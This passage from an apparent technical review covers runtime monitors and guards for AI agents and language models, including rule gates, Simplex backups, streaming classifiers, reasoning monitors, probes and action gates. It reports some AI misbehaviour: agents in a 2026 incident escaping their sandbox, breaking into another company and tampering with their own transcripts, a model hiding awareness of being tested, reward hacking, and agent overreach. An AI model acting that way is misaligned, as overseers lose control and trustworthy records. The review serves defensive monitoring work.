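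Ray also gives a rule that no such gate can enforce: every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate must allow or block it before it is clear whether a confirmation will follow. If the gate allows the payment and the agent never confirms, the money is already gone. If it blocks the payment, it may stop an agent that would have confirmed. Software could enforce the rule if it could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived and then release both, but the kind of gate Ray studies has to decide on each call as it comes.

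People can sometimes replace an unenforceable rule with a similar one that a gate can enforce. For example, "the agent does nothing else between a payment and its confirmation" is a safety property, and a gate can enforce it by blocking every other action until the confirmation. The gate still can't make the agent confirm. It also can't enforce the stronger version of the authentication rule, because it can't make an agent log in, only stop it from reading data.

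The theorem also assumes that a blocked action has no effect on the world. This is reasonable for a bank transfer, but missing a dose of some medicines is dangerous, so a hospital would also need a rule for what happens after the system blocks a dose.

### Written limits in three systems

AgentSpec applies its rules before an action, after the result comes back and when the agent finishes its task. A rule can stop the agent, ask the user, carry out a predefined action or have the model reconsider. Wang and colleagues tested it on an agent that performs household tasks with a robotic arm. One of their rules allows pouring only onto objects from a list, such as houseplants, so the agent can't pour water onto a laptop. That rule alone prevented 96 of 250 risky scenarios. The full set of rules reduced the share of hazardous tasks the agent carried out, which had been as high as 79% in one category,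 to zero in all ten categories. The agent's success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

The results for an agent that writes and runs code were less clear-cut. Given 750 risky instructions, the agent tried to run a program 422 times, and the rules stopped 333 of those programs for inspection. Wang and colleagues then judged 58 of the 333 to be harmless. Most of the 89 programs the rules let through did not contain the flaw the instruction had asked for. Testing a rule's conditions took less than 3 milliseconds on average, compared with about 25 seconds for a whole coding task. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the hazards in the test, so the results apply to dangers that a rule's author already knows about.

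Some rules, such as "don't block exits", depend on the robot's surroundings, and a designer can't list every doorway in advance. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which fills in these details while the robot operates. A designer supplies general rules in English and a description of what the robot can do. A language model then reads those rules together with a map of nearby places and objects, and writes specific constraints in temporal logic. For example, if a person is standing in the hallway, it can add a constraint to avoid that person.

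A second stage checks the plan proposed by the robot's main language model against these constraints. It uses control synthesis, a method for computing behaviour that satisfies a formula, to find the plan closest to the original that obeys the constraints. The model that writes the constraints uses the designer's rules and the map, and is kept separate from the user's prompts so that a malicious prompt can't make it drop a rule.

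Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard against jailbreak attacks that asked for harmful behaviour, in simulation and on a wheeled robot whose planner used GPT-4o. RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92% to below 2.5%, with no loss of performance on safe plans. The second stage guarantees that plans obey the formulas it receives, but RoboGuard still depends on a language model to express the English rules correctly as formulas.

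TwinGridShield checks an agent's commands to a power network by first trying them on a simulated copy. The agent can propose changing a generator's output, disconnecting a line or cutting off some demand. The software applies the command to the copy, calculates the new flows and releases the command only if the result meets every limit. Otherwise it withholds the command, lists the limits it would violate and alerts a human operator or a separately certified controller.

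Rafy tested this on a standard model network with 14 junctions and 20 lines. A random generator took the place of a compromised agent and proposed 421 unsafe commands in 500 trials. A format check let through all 421, and a filter for suspicious phrases let through 210. TwinGridShield let through none, and 95% of its checks took less than half a millisecond.

As Rafy points out, that zero shows only that the software applies its own rules correctly, because the same simulation also determined which commands counted as unsafe. A second experiment is more informative about real networks. Rafy kept the simulation unchanged and altered the conditions used to judge the outcome:

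| Error in the simulation | Unsafe commands accepted at 5% error | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings of demand too high or too low, by up to this amount | 1.94% | 4.02% | 5.63% |
| Lines able to carry less than their listed rating, by this amount | 10.24% | 16.85% | 30.09% |

Errors in demand can partly cancel out across the network, but overstated line ratings all make the check more likely to pass unsafe commands. If the simulation lists a line at 100 MW and the line can really carry 80, a command that puts 90 MW on it will pass. Operators could allow for this by setting the limits lower, but the check would then refuse some harmless commands. The experiments also tested only single commands and used a simplified calculation of power flow, which leaves out voltage problems and failures that spread from one line to the next.

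### Writing the right specification

An enforcer applies the rule it has, even if that rule differs from what its author meant. Most people who know what an agent should avoid, such as pharmacists, don't write temporal logic, so it would help if a language model could translate their requirements. Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck of the field. Their main evidence is that, on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of machine translations into a planning language kept the original meaning.

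The figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked models to translate descriptions of small planning problems into PDDL, a standard language for planning software. Each description gave a starting situation and a goal, such as rearranging stacks of blocks. To judge a translation, they converted it and a correct version into graphs of objects and facts, added any facts that the goal implied, and checked whether the two graphs matched.

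Without extra training, GPT-4o produced text that software could parse in 96.1% of cases and a solvable planning problem in 94.4%, but only 24.8% of its translations were correct. A wrong translation can still be a solvable problem. If the user wants the red block on the blue one and the model writes the reverse, planning software will find a plan and report no error. The 34.2% is the score of Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, after training on examples from the benchmark. The range therefore consists of two scores, from two 2024 models.

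These scores may not apply directly to safety rules. The benchmark covers only three artificial settings: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. Many of the errors occurred because the models added object types, such as "block", in settings whose definitions don't use them, and accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored these additions. The test also requires a complete planning problem, whereas a rule like the dorvane ceiling may be one line.

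Newer models have done far better on a narrower task. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, gave six models from 2025 a set of 90 goals, many of them for testing video games. The models translated only the goal, because software can read the starting situation from the game. They were right in 92% to 96% of cases. Half of the goals could not be expressed in the vocabulary provided, and the correct answer was to say so, but each model wrote a formula for two to four of those 45. If the goal were a safety rule, this kind of error would produce a formula that appeared to enforce the rule but enforced something else.

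In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) tried to catch such errors automatically. Their software checks that a translation parses, uses the right vocabulary and has a valid solution, and a second language model compares it with the original description. If a check fails, the first model tries again. Translations that passed every check could still differ from the reference version, sometimes by a wide margin. The problem persisted with the newer models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

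Evidence on temporal logic is more relevant to safety rules. Dantas and colleagues report that leading models write grammatically valid formulas more than 90% of the time, but they found no study in which models got the meaning right more than 90% of the time across open-ended tasks.

People can also write the rules, as Wang and colleagues did for AgentSpec. They needed 25 rules for the 750 coding scenarios and 12 for the 250 household ones. They also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules. In eight driving scenarios, the human-written rules prevented every violation and o1's prevented five. One of o1's rules applied the 30 km/h limit only in the fast lane. In the household tests, o1's rules missed about 29% of the hazardous cases, and one banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a plant. People make mistakes too, as the Shanghai hospital's revised rule for nasal sprays suggests, but a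 pharmacist can read a rule of a few lines and correct it.

In some fields, much of the specification already exists. Power lines have ratings and medicines have maximum doses, so a language model doesn't need to translate them. Du and Chan (2026) recommend building on such limits in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of language models in control systems. In the design they favour, the language model adjusts targets and settings every few seconds or minutes, and its outputs pass through a safety filter. A conventional controller with proven stability handles the physical process at millisecond speed. They add that the field still largely lacks proofs of stability for the combined system. Existing limits can also be out of date, and Rafy's experiment with overstated line ratings shows how much protection can be lost as a result.

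Software can find some mistakes in a set of rules before anyone relies on it. A basic test checks whether each rule can ever be violated, since a rule that can't be is probably an error. Ray proves that no program can answer this question for every set of rules if the rules may use two counters that go down as well as up. A program can always answer it if counters only go up and each rule compares one counter with a fixed number. Daily caps and "authenticate first" rules meet these conditions. The test would miss a dorvane ceiling mistyped as 12,000 mg, because a large enough overdose would still violate it.

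## Monitors that run while the model works

Blocking a dangerous order is enough to keep a patient under the dorvane ceiling, but a moving vehicle keeps going when a command is blocked. Control engineers therefore pair the monitor with a backup that can take over, and the monitor has to trigger it early. Monitors for language models also have to act early, but with much less certainty about how close the system is to harm.

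### A trusted backup for an untrusted controller

Runtime assurance is an engineering pattern in which a simple, trusted monitor and backup supervise a controller that nobody can fully verify. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) introduces it with an incident from May 2016, when a student F-16 pilot passed out over Arizona in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Software called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level, pulled the nose up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The controller in this case was a person, but it could also be a neural network.

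The best-known version is Simplex. An advanced controller runs the system in normal conditions, a backup controller does something simple such as braking, and a switch moves control from one to the other. The switch has to act while the backup can still keep the system safe, which may be well before anything has gone wrong.

Suppose a driverless shuttle is travelling at its top speed, v = 20 metres per second, towards a stopped lorry. The backup brakes at A = 5 m/s² and must stop the shuttle at least D = 2 metres short. The monitor measures the distance d once every τ = 0.5 seconds. It leaves the advanced controller in charge only while

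d > D + vτ + v²/(2A)

The last term is the braking distance, 40 metres, and the middle term is the 10 metres that the shuttle covers before the next measurement. The threshold is therefore 52 metres. If the monitor measures 52.1 metres, the advanced controller keeps control. Half a second later the distance is 42.1 metres, so the backup takes over and the shuttle stops 2.1 metres from the lorry.

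An engineer who left out the middle term would set the threshold at 42 metres. The monitor could then measure 42.1 metres, wait half a second and hand over control at 32.1, and the shuttle would hit the lorry at about 9 metres per second. Measuring every tenth of a second would lower the correct threshold to 44 metres, so a faster monitor lets the advanced controller do more of the driving.

Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, used a theorem prover, software that checks mathematical proofs, to verify designs like this for drones at NASA. Their proof that a design is safe has three parts:

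- The system starts in a safe state.
- While the advanced controller runs, the system stays safe, and if the switching condition fails, the backup can still take over.
- Once the backup takes over, it keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

The proof treats the advanced controller as a black box and assumes only physical limits such as a top speed, so developers can replace a neural network with a newer one without redoing the proof. A separate condition determines when control returns to the advanced controller. In one of the NASA examples, a drone moves sideways to avoid an oncoming aircraft, and its normal controller resumes only when the other aircraft is a set distance behind the drone.

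As with a shield, the guarantee fails if the numbers are wrong. If a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², the shuttle needs 50 metres to stop, so a handover at 42.1 metres ends in a collision.

### Changing a command as little as possible

The shuttle in the Simplex example drives at full speed and then brakes as hard as it can. A filter avoids this by adjusting each command instead of replacing the controller. If the advanced controller asks for u_des, the filter sends the command u that

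minimises ‖u − u_des‖, subject to u keeping the system in the safe set

A request that is already safe goes through unchanged. One common way to build such a filter is a control barrier function, which tightens the limits gradually as the margin of safety shrinks. For the shuttle, the margin is the distance that would be left over after braking, h = d − D − v²/(2A). The filter requires that

dh/dt ≥ −αh

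so the margin can never shrink by more than a fixed proportion per second. Working this through for the shuttle gives a cap on its acceleration a:

a ≤ A(αh/v − 1)

If α is 0.5 per second, the speed is 20 metres per second, and we ignore the delay between measurements, the cap changes with distance as follows.

| Distance to the lorry | Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 122 m | 80 m | +5 m/s² |
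| 82 m | 40 m | 0 (the shuttle may hold its speed) |
| 62 m | 20 m | −2.5 m/s² (half braking) |
| 42 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

At 62 metres, the filter brakes at half strength if the advanced controller's command is to hold speed, but does nothing if the command is to brake at 3 m/s². A shield makes the same kind of correction where engineers can list the states and actions one by one.

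### Checking the backup plan at run time

Simplex needs a backup that engineers have proved safe in advance, and for complicated systems such a backup can be hard to build. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, drop this requirement by checking each backup plan just before the system might need it. At every time step:

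1. The advanced controller proposes a command, such as "hold speed".
2. The backup controller writes a complete plan that begins with that command and then, for example, brakes to a stop.
3. A decision module simulates the plan. If the plan is safe indefinitely, the module stores it in place of the old one. Otherwise it keeps the old one.
4. The system carries out the next command in the stored plan.

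If the simulation takes too long, the module abandons it and the system continues with the stored plan. Safety follows by induction, because the system starts with a safe plan and the module only replaces it with another safe plan. Neither controller therefore needs to be correct, but the decision module and its model of the physics must be. Each plan must also end somewhere the system can remain, such as parked at the roadside or, for aircraft, circling on paths that don't cross.

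Mehmood and colleagues simulated 15 F-16s crossing a circle under the control of neural networks. The networks alone caused a collision, but inside the new design they kept all the aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart. A decision module that rejected every plan would also satisfy the safety theorem, so the researchers proved a second theorem, that the advanced controller's commands are always carried out if they always leave a safe way out and the backup and decision module perform as well as possible.

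### From vehicles to language models

Software can stop a chatbot between one token and the next, and a short refusal can serve as a backup without proof that it is safe. Stopping an agent is less simple, because one that stops halfway through cooking dinner may leave the stove on. Nobody can calculate how far a half-written reply is from a harmful one, the way a formula gives a car's braking distance, so the monitor has to estimate it from whatever evidence its access to the model provides.

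| Monitor | What it reads | When it can interrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming classifier | The text of the reply so far | After any token |
| Reasoning monitor | The model's unedited chain of thought | After any step of reasoning |
| Probe | The model's internal activity | During the computation of a token |
| Risk predictor | The observed state of an agent and its surroundings | Before the agent's next action |

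### Scoring a reply token by token

Most chat services display a reply as the model writes it. If a classifier needs the complete reply, the service must either make the user wait or show unchecked text. A streaming classifier scores the reply after every token and can cut it off partway. It needs only the text, so one classifier can monitor many models.

Developers must decide what the classifier should recognise in an unfinished reply. Qwen3Guard-Stream, an openly available classifier, learned to find the point where a reply has become unsafe. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is too late. For example, the words "To build a bomb, first you must" contain no dangerous information, but the next few words probably will.

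Their classifier, StreamGuard, forecasts instead. To make the training data, the researchers took a partial reply and had four language models continue it four times each. A safety classifier scored the 16 finished versions from 0 to 1, and the average became the target for that partial reply:

v = (1/M) Σ O(xₘ), with M = 16

Here xₘ is one finished version and O is its harm score. A harmless opening such as "The" gets a low target even if the original reply turned out to be harmful, because most continuations of it are harmless.

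Kavumba and colleagues tested StreamGuard on 813 unsafe replies in which annotators had marked the sentence where the harm began. To limit false alarms, they counted an alarm only when the classifier gave two unsafe verdicts in a row.

| Classifier (8 billion parameters) | Alarm by the end of the marked sentence | Later alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict setting | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% |

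The first column counts an alarm as on time even if a user could already have read almost all of the unsafe sentence. StreamGuard also flagged 4.5% of harmless replies that resembled unsafe ones. Training it on the worst of the 16 continuations instead of the average raised on-time alarms to 95.1% and false alarms to 6.8%.

Judging a reply before it ends is slightly less accurate than judging it whole. On a score out of 100 that combines misses with false alarms, StreamGuard averaged 81.9 across six tests, and the best classifiers that read the whole reply averaged 83.6.

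### Keeping up with the model

A streaming classifier can hold back the next token only if it finishes its decision before that token appears. Kavumba and colleagues express this as a ratio:

ρ = r / g

Here r is the monitor's time per decision and g is the model's time per token. The ratio must stay below one. In measurements, seven streaming classifiers took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision. The smaller of two Llama 3 versions took 9.8 milliseconds per token, and the larger took 99.2.

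| Classifier | Time per decision | ρ with the 8-billion-parameter model | ρ with the 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest (0.3 billion parameters) | 2.4 ms | 0.243 | 0.024 |
| Medium (3 billion) | 6.0 ms | 0.616 | 0.061 |
| Largest (8 billion) | 9.5 ms | 0.969 | 0.096 |

All the pairings passed, but the largest classifier barely kept up with a model of its own size, with a ratio of 0.969. That ratio is an average, so some individual decisions probably arrive late. It also moves towards one if a provider speeds up its model but not the classifier.

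Suppose a monitor takes 25 milliseconds per decision and the model takes 10 milliseconds per token, so that ρ is 2.5. By the researchers' formula, ⌈ρ⌉ − 1 = 2 extra tokens reach the user while the monitor makes one decision. If the monitor scores every token in turn, it falls further behind as the model writes, and after one second the model has written 100 tokens and the monitor has scored 40. A monitor that scores only every fifth token would have 50 milliseconds per decision and would keep up, but harmful text could then continue for several tokens before the next check.

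Speed also matters because the user may have read or copied text before the software deletes it from the screen. The usual remedy is a buffer that holds the newest tokens until the monitor has passed them, but a slow monitor then delays the text. If the buffer holds the entire reply, the monitor becomes an output check, so the difference between checking "during" and "after" can be just the number of tokens the software holds back.

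### Setting the alarm threshold

A streaming monitor can check a single reply hundreds of times, and each check can raise a false alarm. If each of 500 tokens had an independent 0.1% chance of triggering one, the monitor would interrupt 39% of harmless replies. Scores for neighbouring tokens tend to be correlated, so the real figure would be lower, but a threshold that works well for single judgements can still be far too sensitive for a stream.

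The monitor in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, by Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, raises an alarm when a score from an external model crosses a threshold. They set the threshold using risk control, a group of statistical methods that limit how often a chosen kind of error occurs. On mathematical reasoning and on deliberate attempts to provoke unsafe answers, this simple design was competitive with more advanced monitors based on sequential hypothesis testing, which weighs evidence as it accumulates.

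One common form of risk control works as follows. An operator who wants to miss no more than 5% of unsafe replies collects n unsafe replies that the monitor has never seen and records the highest score that each one reaches at any point. The operator then chooses the highest threshold for which

(m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 0.05

where m is the number of those replies that never cross the threshold. With 199 replies, m can be at most 9. The added 1 in each part allows for the new reply that the monitor has yet to judge. The chance of missing that reply is then at most 5%, averaged over the possible samples that the operator might have collected.

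The guarantee covers only new replies that resemble the sample. Attackers look for replies that don't, so calibrating the monitor on last year's jailbreaks gives an operator no guarantee against this year's. The rule also limits only misses, not false alarms. If the monitor's scores separate safe from unsafe replies badly, the rule will set a threshold that stops a great many harmless replies.

### Reading the written reasoning

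A monitor that reads the chain of thought can interrupt the model before it answers. It needs the reasoning as the model wrote it, but some commercial services return only a summary or no reasoning. Such a monitor therefore suits developers and organisations that run open models themselves.

*Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a monitor that looks for faulty reasoning instead of harmful content. It splits the reasoning at blank lines, or after 512 tokens if there is none, and sends each step to a second language model with the question and all earlier steps. The second model checks for six faults: misreading the task, invalid logic, miscalculation, repetition without progress, drifting off the subject and jumping to a conclusion. If it finds one, it quotes the faulty passage, and the software halts the first model. Overlooking the daily maximum for dorvane,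 for example, would count as misreading the task.

The monitor identified the first bad step in 92% of 600 faulty chains of thought. It did worst on invalid logic, at 77%. The same checking model found only 59% of the first bad steps without the list of faults. The monitor wrongly flagged 2.07% of correct chains in one collection and 5.75% in another.

The researchers also tested attacks on the reasoning itself. One plants corrupted examples in the prompt to lead the model to a wrong answer, and the monitor cut the attack's success rate against DeepSeek-V3.2 from 89% to 0.5%. Halting the model stops the attack, but the user still doesn't get a correct answer. Another attack traps the model in an endless loop, and the monitor reduced the running time from 428 seconds to less than 4. On ordinary maths problems, responses took 14% less time with the monitor, probably because it cut some faulty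 attempts short.

A language model is a slow monitor, but this one judges a whole step at a time, so it has longer to make each decision. At 10 milliseconds per token, the first model takes about five seconds to write a 512-token step, and the monitor can judge that step while the first model writes the next one.

An incident at OpenAI shows how much warning written reasoning might give. In July 2026, AI agents working on a cybersecurity test there escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some observers took this as proof that monitoring doesn't work, but Henry (2026) replies in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the relevant monitor wasn't running. OpenAI reported that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. This is the company's estimate of its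 own product's performance, made after the fact. Still, with a day's notice, the monitor's speed would hardly have mattered.

The incident also gives a reason for doubt, because the agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found successful small-scale tampering in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, and could not rule out that it had missed more skilful attempts. A monitor that reads reasoning as the model produces it is less vulnerable to later editing, but the model can still tailor its reasoning to a reader.

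Reasoning that looks honest may still leave out what determined the answer. When a model needs many written steps to solve a problem, a monitor can read them, but newer models need fewer. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

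### Reading internal activity

Whatever a model leaves unwritten, it still has to compute. For each token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads them, often with a formula as simple as

score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The model has already computed h, so the probe adds very little work and can raise an alarm before the token appears.

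Goodfire, a company that sells tools for examining models, describes probes for reward hacking in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026). A model reward hacks when it gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire found a clear internal signal that accompanies the cheating and reports that its probes can detect it in real time and at large scale.

Training a probe takes labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tried to avoid needing them by selecting individual neurons, the model's smallest computing units, based on which texts activate them. In open models, these neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They are therefore most useful for a new danger for which nobody has collected examples.

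A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a more open-ended tool, the natural language autoencoder. One language model turns a list of activations into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry the information needed to rebuild them. This training does not require the description to be true, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods.

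When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool found cases where the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, although its writing didn't mention this. A monitor that read only the writing would have missed them. The audit used the tool to investigate the model, not to interrupt it while it worked, and generating a description takes far more computation than running a probe.

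Lindsey thinks the decline in readable reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations. These tools may not be ready for the hardest cases. Henry quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models, complex environments and long chains of thought.

Access is the other obstacle. A hospital that rents a model over the internet never receives its activations, so it depends on the developer to run any probe. An organisation with an open model can run its own, but Kavumba and colleagues point out that such a detector has to be rebuilt for each new model. Even investigators can lack access. METR's staff spent six days at OpenAI after the July breach but could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

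### Predicting an unsafe state

An agent can reach a dangerous situation through steps that are each harmless on their own. For example, a household robot might put a pot on the stove, then go to the front door to collect a parcel. Suppose a rule forbids it from leaving the kitchen for more than ten minutes with the stove on. A gate that applies this rule literally won't act until the ten minutes are up, and by then the pot may have boiled dry.

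*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) estimates the danger earlier. Its monitor needs only a record of what the agent and its surroundings are doing, not the model's text or activations. Experts reduce each situation to a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. The software then records the agent performing the task 30 times and counts how often each combination of facts leads to each of the others. In the paper's example, a robot in the kitchen with the stove off turned the stove on at 31 of 184 steps, which gives a probability of about 17%.

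From such counts the software can calculate the chance that the agent will stay safe. Suppose that at each step a robot outside the kitchen has a 60% chance of returning to turn off the stove, a 30% chance of staying away and a 10% chance of breaking the ten-minute rule. Its probability p of staying safe satisfies

p = 0.6 + 0.3p

so p is 0.6/0.7, or about 86%. If the operator has set a threshold of 90%, the monitor intervenes now, while the robot can still go back.

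The researchers tried two interventions on a simulated household agent that ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The monitor either halted the agent or added a warning to its prompt and let it continue.

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Halt | 30% | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Halt | 50% | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt | 70% | 5.20% | 20.31% |
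| Halt | 90% | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn and continue | 90% | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Halting at the strictest threshold prevented almost all the unsafe outcomes but left about 90% of tasks unfinished. The warning preserved most of the agent's usefulness but let through more than five times as many unsafe outcomes as halting did. Unlike Simplex, which passes control to a backup that engineers trust, this method sends the warning to the same model that created the danger, and that model might not act on it.

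The monitor was fast enough for this work. With the probabilities calculated in advance, it made each decision in less than 50 milliseconds, a small fraction of the time a language model needs to choose an action.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested the method in a driving simulator, where the monitor predicted every violation in seven scenarios. At a threshold of 70%, it gave its longest warning, 38.66 seconds, but also raised an alarm in every safe run. At 30%, it raised no false alarms, and its warnings ranged from 15.84 seconds down to 0.01 seconds, which is too short for any car to respond.

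Thirty runs is also a small number. The researchers calculate that a formal guarantee on the driving predictions would take between 185 and 1,016 runs. More runs wouldn't correct a poor choice of facts, because the method assumes the future depends only on the facts in its list. If the list includes whether the stove is on but not how much water is in the pot, a full pot and a nearly dry one get the same estimate.

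## Checks on finished answers and proposed actions

A check on a finished answer or proposed action can examine the whole of it, while a monitor that works during generation has to judge half-written text or forecast what an agent will do next. Output checks differ mainly in how they evaluate the output. Some compare it with a required format or a set of rules, some use a trained classifier or a second language model, and some recalculate the result.

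### Validators and rules

A schema lists the fields a tool call must contain and the values each field may take. For a dorvane order, it might require a patient number, a dose in milligrams and a number of doses per day. A validator compares the order with the schema and returns either "valid" or a list of errors. The software usually sends any errors back to the model for another try.

Small models make many errors of this kind. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested five open Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, as customer-service agents for a shop, an airline and a telephone company. The checking software stopped 1,702 tool calls, of which 551 were invalid in form, nearly all because an agent tried to use a tool that only the customer's phone could run.

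A well-formed order can still be wrong, so a rule check compares its content with written limits and with the organisation's records. In the same tests, 572 of the stopped calls lacked authority, often because the customer hadn't confirmed the change. Another 411 came too early, for example before the agent had looked up the order it wanted to alter, and 313 were things the company never allows. (Some calls had more than one fault.)

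Strict checks can also reject good work. For *VerifierBench* (2026), language models wrote programs to check the results of agents' tasks. In one shopping task, the program by GPT-5.6 Sol accepted only structured data from one tool, but the tool returned a bare customer number, so the program rejected all nine correct results without examining the order. Programs by Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 could read the bare number and judged all 17 test cases correctly.

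A bad rule can block an entire service. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a language model to turn companies' written policies into rules. One policy required customers to be authenticated before any action, and the model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had logged in, including the two tools that perform the login. Simple automatic tests of the rules' structure repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% of those for a shop.

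### Classifiers and judges

A schema check cannot detect whether the sentence written for the doctor is misleading. A trained classifier works like the prompt classifiers described earlier, but it checks the answer, so it can catch a harmful reply to a harmless-looking request. If it scores the answer token by token, it becomes a streaming monitor.

The threshold matters as much as the classifier. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) set each classifier's threshold to catch 95% of the harmful texts in a collection. On one collection of offensive language, the best existing method then flagged 75.2% of harmless texts. Their own method, which learns what ordinary requests look like and flags anything unusual, flagged 2.0%. But the harmless texts were requests to an AI assistant, so their method may partly have been distinguishing requests from other kinds of writing.

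A second language model can act as a judge. It receives the answer, the policy and often the conversation, and returns a verdict with a reason. Kumar and colleagues estimate that such judges are typically five to ten times slower than classifiers. Yu and colleagues rebuilt a gate that consults a language model before every change to a customer's records. With this gate, simulated conversations took 74% longer on average. Their own rules, by contrast, took microseconds per decision.

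Programs and judges also make different mistakes. *AgentProofBench* (2026) compares checking programs that a language model wrote in advance with a language model that judged each result directly, on tasks for web agents. The programs wrongly accepted 3.5% of failed results, and the judge accepted 31.7%. But the programs accepted only 77.8% of correct results, compared with 98.6% for the judge. For a dorvane order, where a wrong approval is much worse than a second look by a pharmacist, the programs' errors would be more acceptable.

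### Recomputing the result

If the dosing assistant enters 1,200 mg in a "daily total" field, a validator will accept the number. A more reliable check ignores that field and calculates the total itself, multiplying 500 mg by three to get 1,500 mg. In engineering, the trusted calculation is usually a simulation. TwinGridShield, for example, tests commands on a copy of the power network. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) tested a similar gate on a simulated local grid. With accurate data, the gate approved 3% of unsafe requests and rejected 3% of safe ones, even though every request was close to the safety limit.

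A solver can also propose a correction. Sankar and colleagues' software searches for a small change that makes a forbidden call acceptable and proves that the changed call obeys the policy. In a test on recorded refusals, it found a correction for 88 of the 252 calls refused because of a wrong value, in a median of 2 milliseconds. The proof covers only the written rules, so a clinician would still have to approve a corrected dose of dorvane.

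| Check | What it reads | Verdict | Typical cost | Usual response to a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema validator | The form of an answer or call | Valid, or a list of errors | Negligible | The model revises |
| Rule check | Content, records and earlier actions | Pass, or the broken rule | Microseconds | Block, or return the rule to the model |
| Trained classifier | The answer, often with the prompt | A score against a threshold | Tens of milliseconds | Withhold the answer |
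| Model as judge | The answer, the policy and the context | A verdict with a reason | Several times that of a classifier | Revise or escalate |
| Trusted solver | Proposed values and a model of the system | A calculated result against limits | Under a millisecond to a fraction of a second | Block, and return the calculation |
| Retrospective audit | Logs and outcomes | A finding about past cases | Staff or computing time, but no delay | Roll back, repair the harm, correct the rule |

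### The action gate

An action gate can use any of these methods except the audit while the proposed action waits. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a gate that uses a language model as the judge. Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs programs on a developer's computer. By default, it asked developers to approve each command, and they accepted 93% of the requests. In auto mode, the judge makes most of these decisions instead.

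The judge doesn't check actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, or edits to files within the project, because developers can review those edits afterwards in version control. It checks everything else, including shell commands and requests to outside services. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the results of tools, which might contain planted instructions. As a result, it can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or invented it.

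The judge first makes a quick decision to allow or block, with instructions to block when in doubt. It reasons through the case and decides again only if the first decision was to block.

| Stage | False alarms, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 real cases of overreach | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

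The second stage removes almost all the false alarms but also increases the number of dangerous actions that get through. The measured miss rate is 17%, but with only 52 real cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

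When the gate blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over. If nobody is available, the program stops. Halting at every block would make long tasks impractical, because at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 200 checked actions has about a 55% chance of at least one false alarm.

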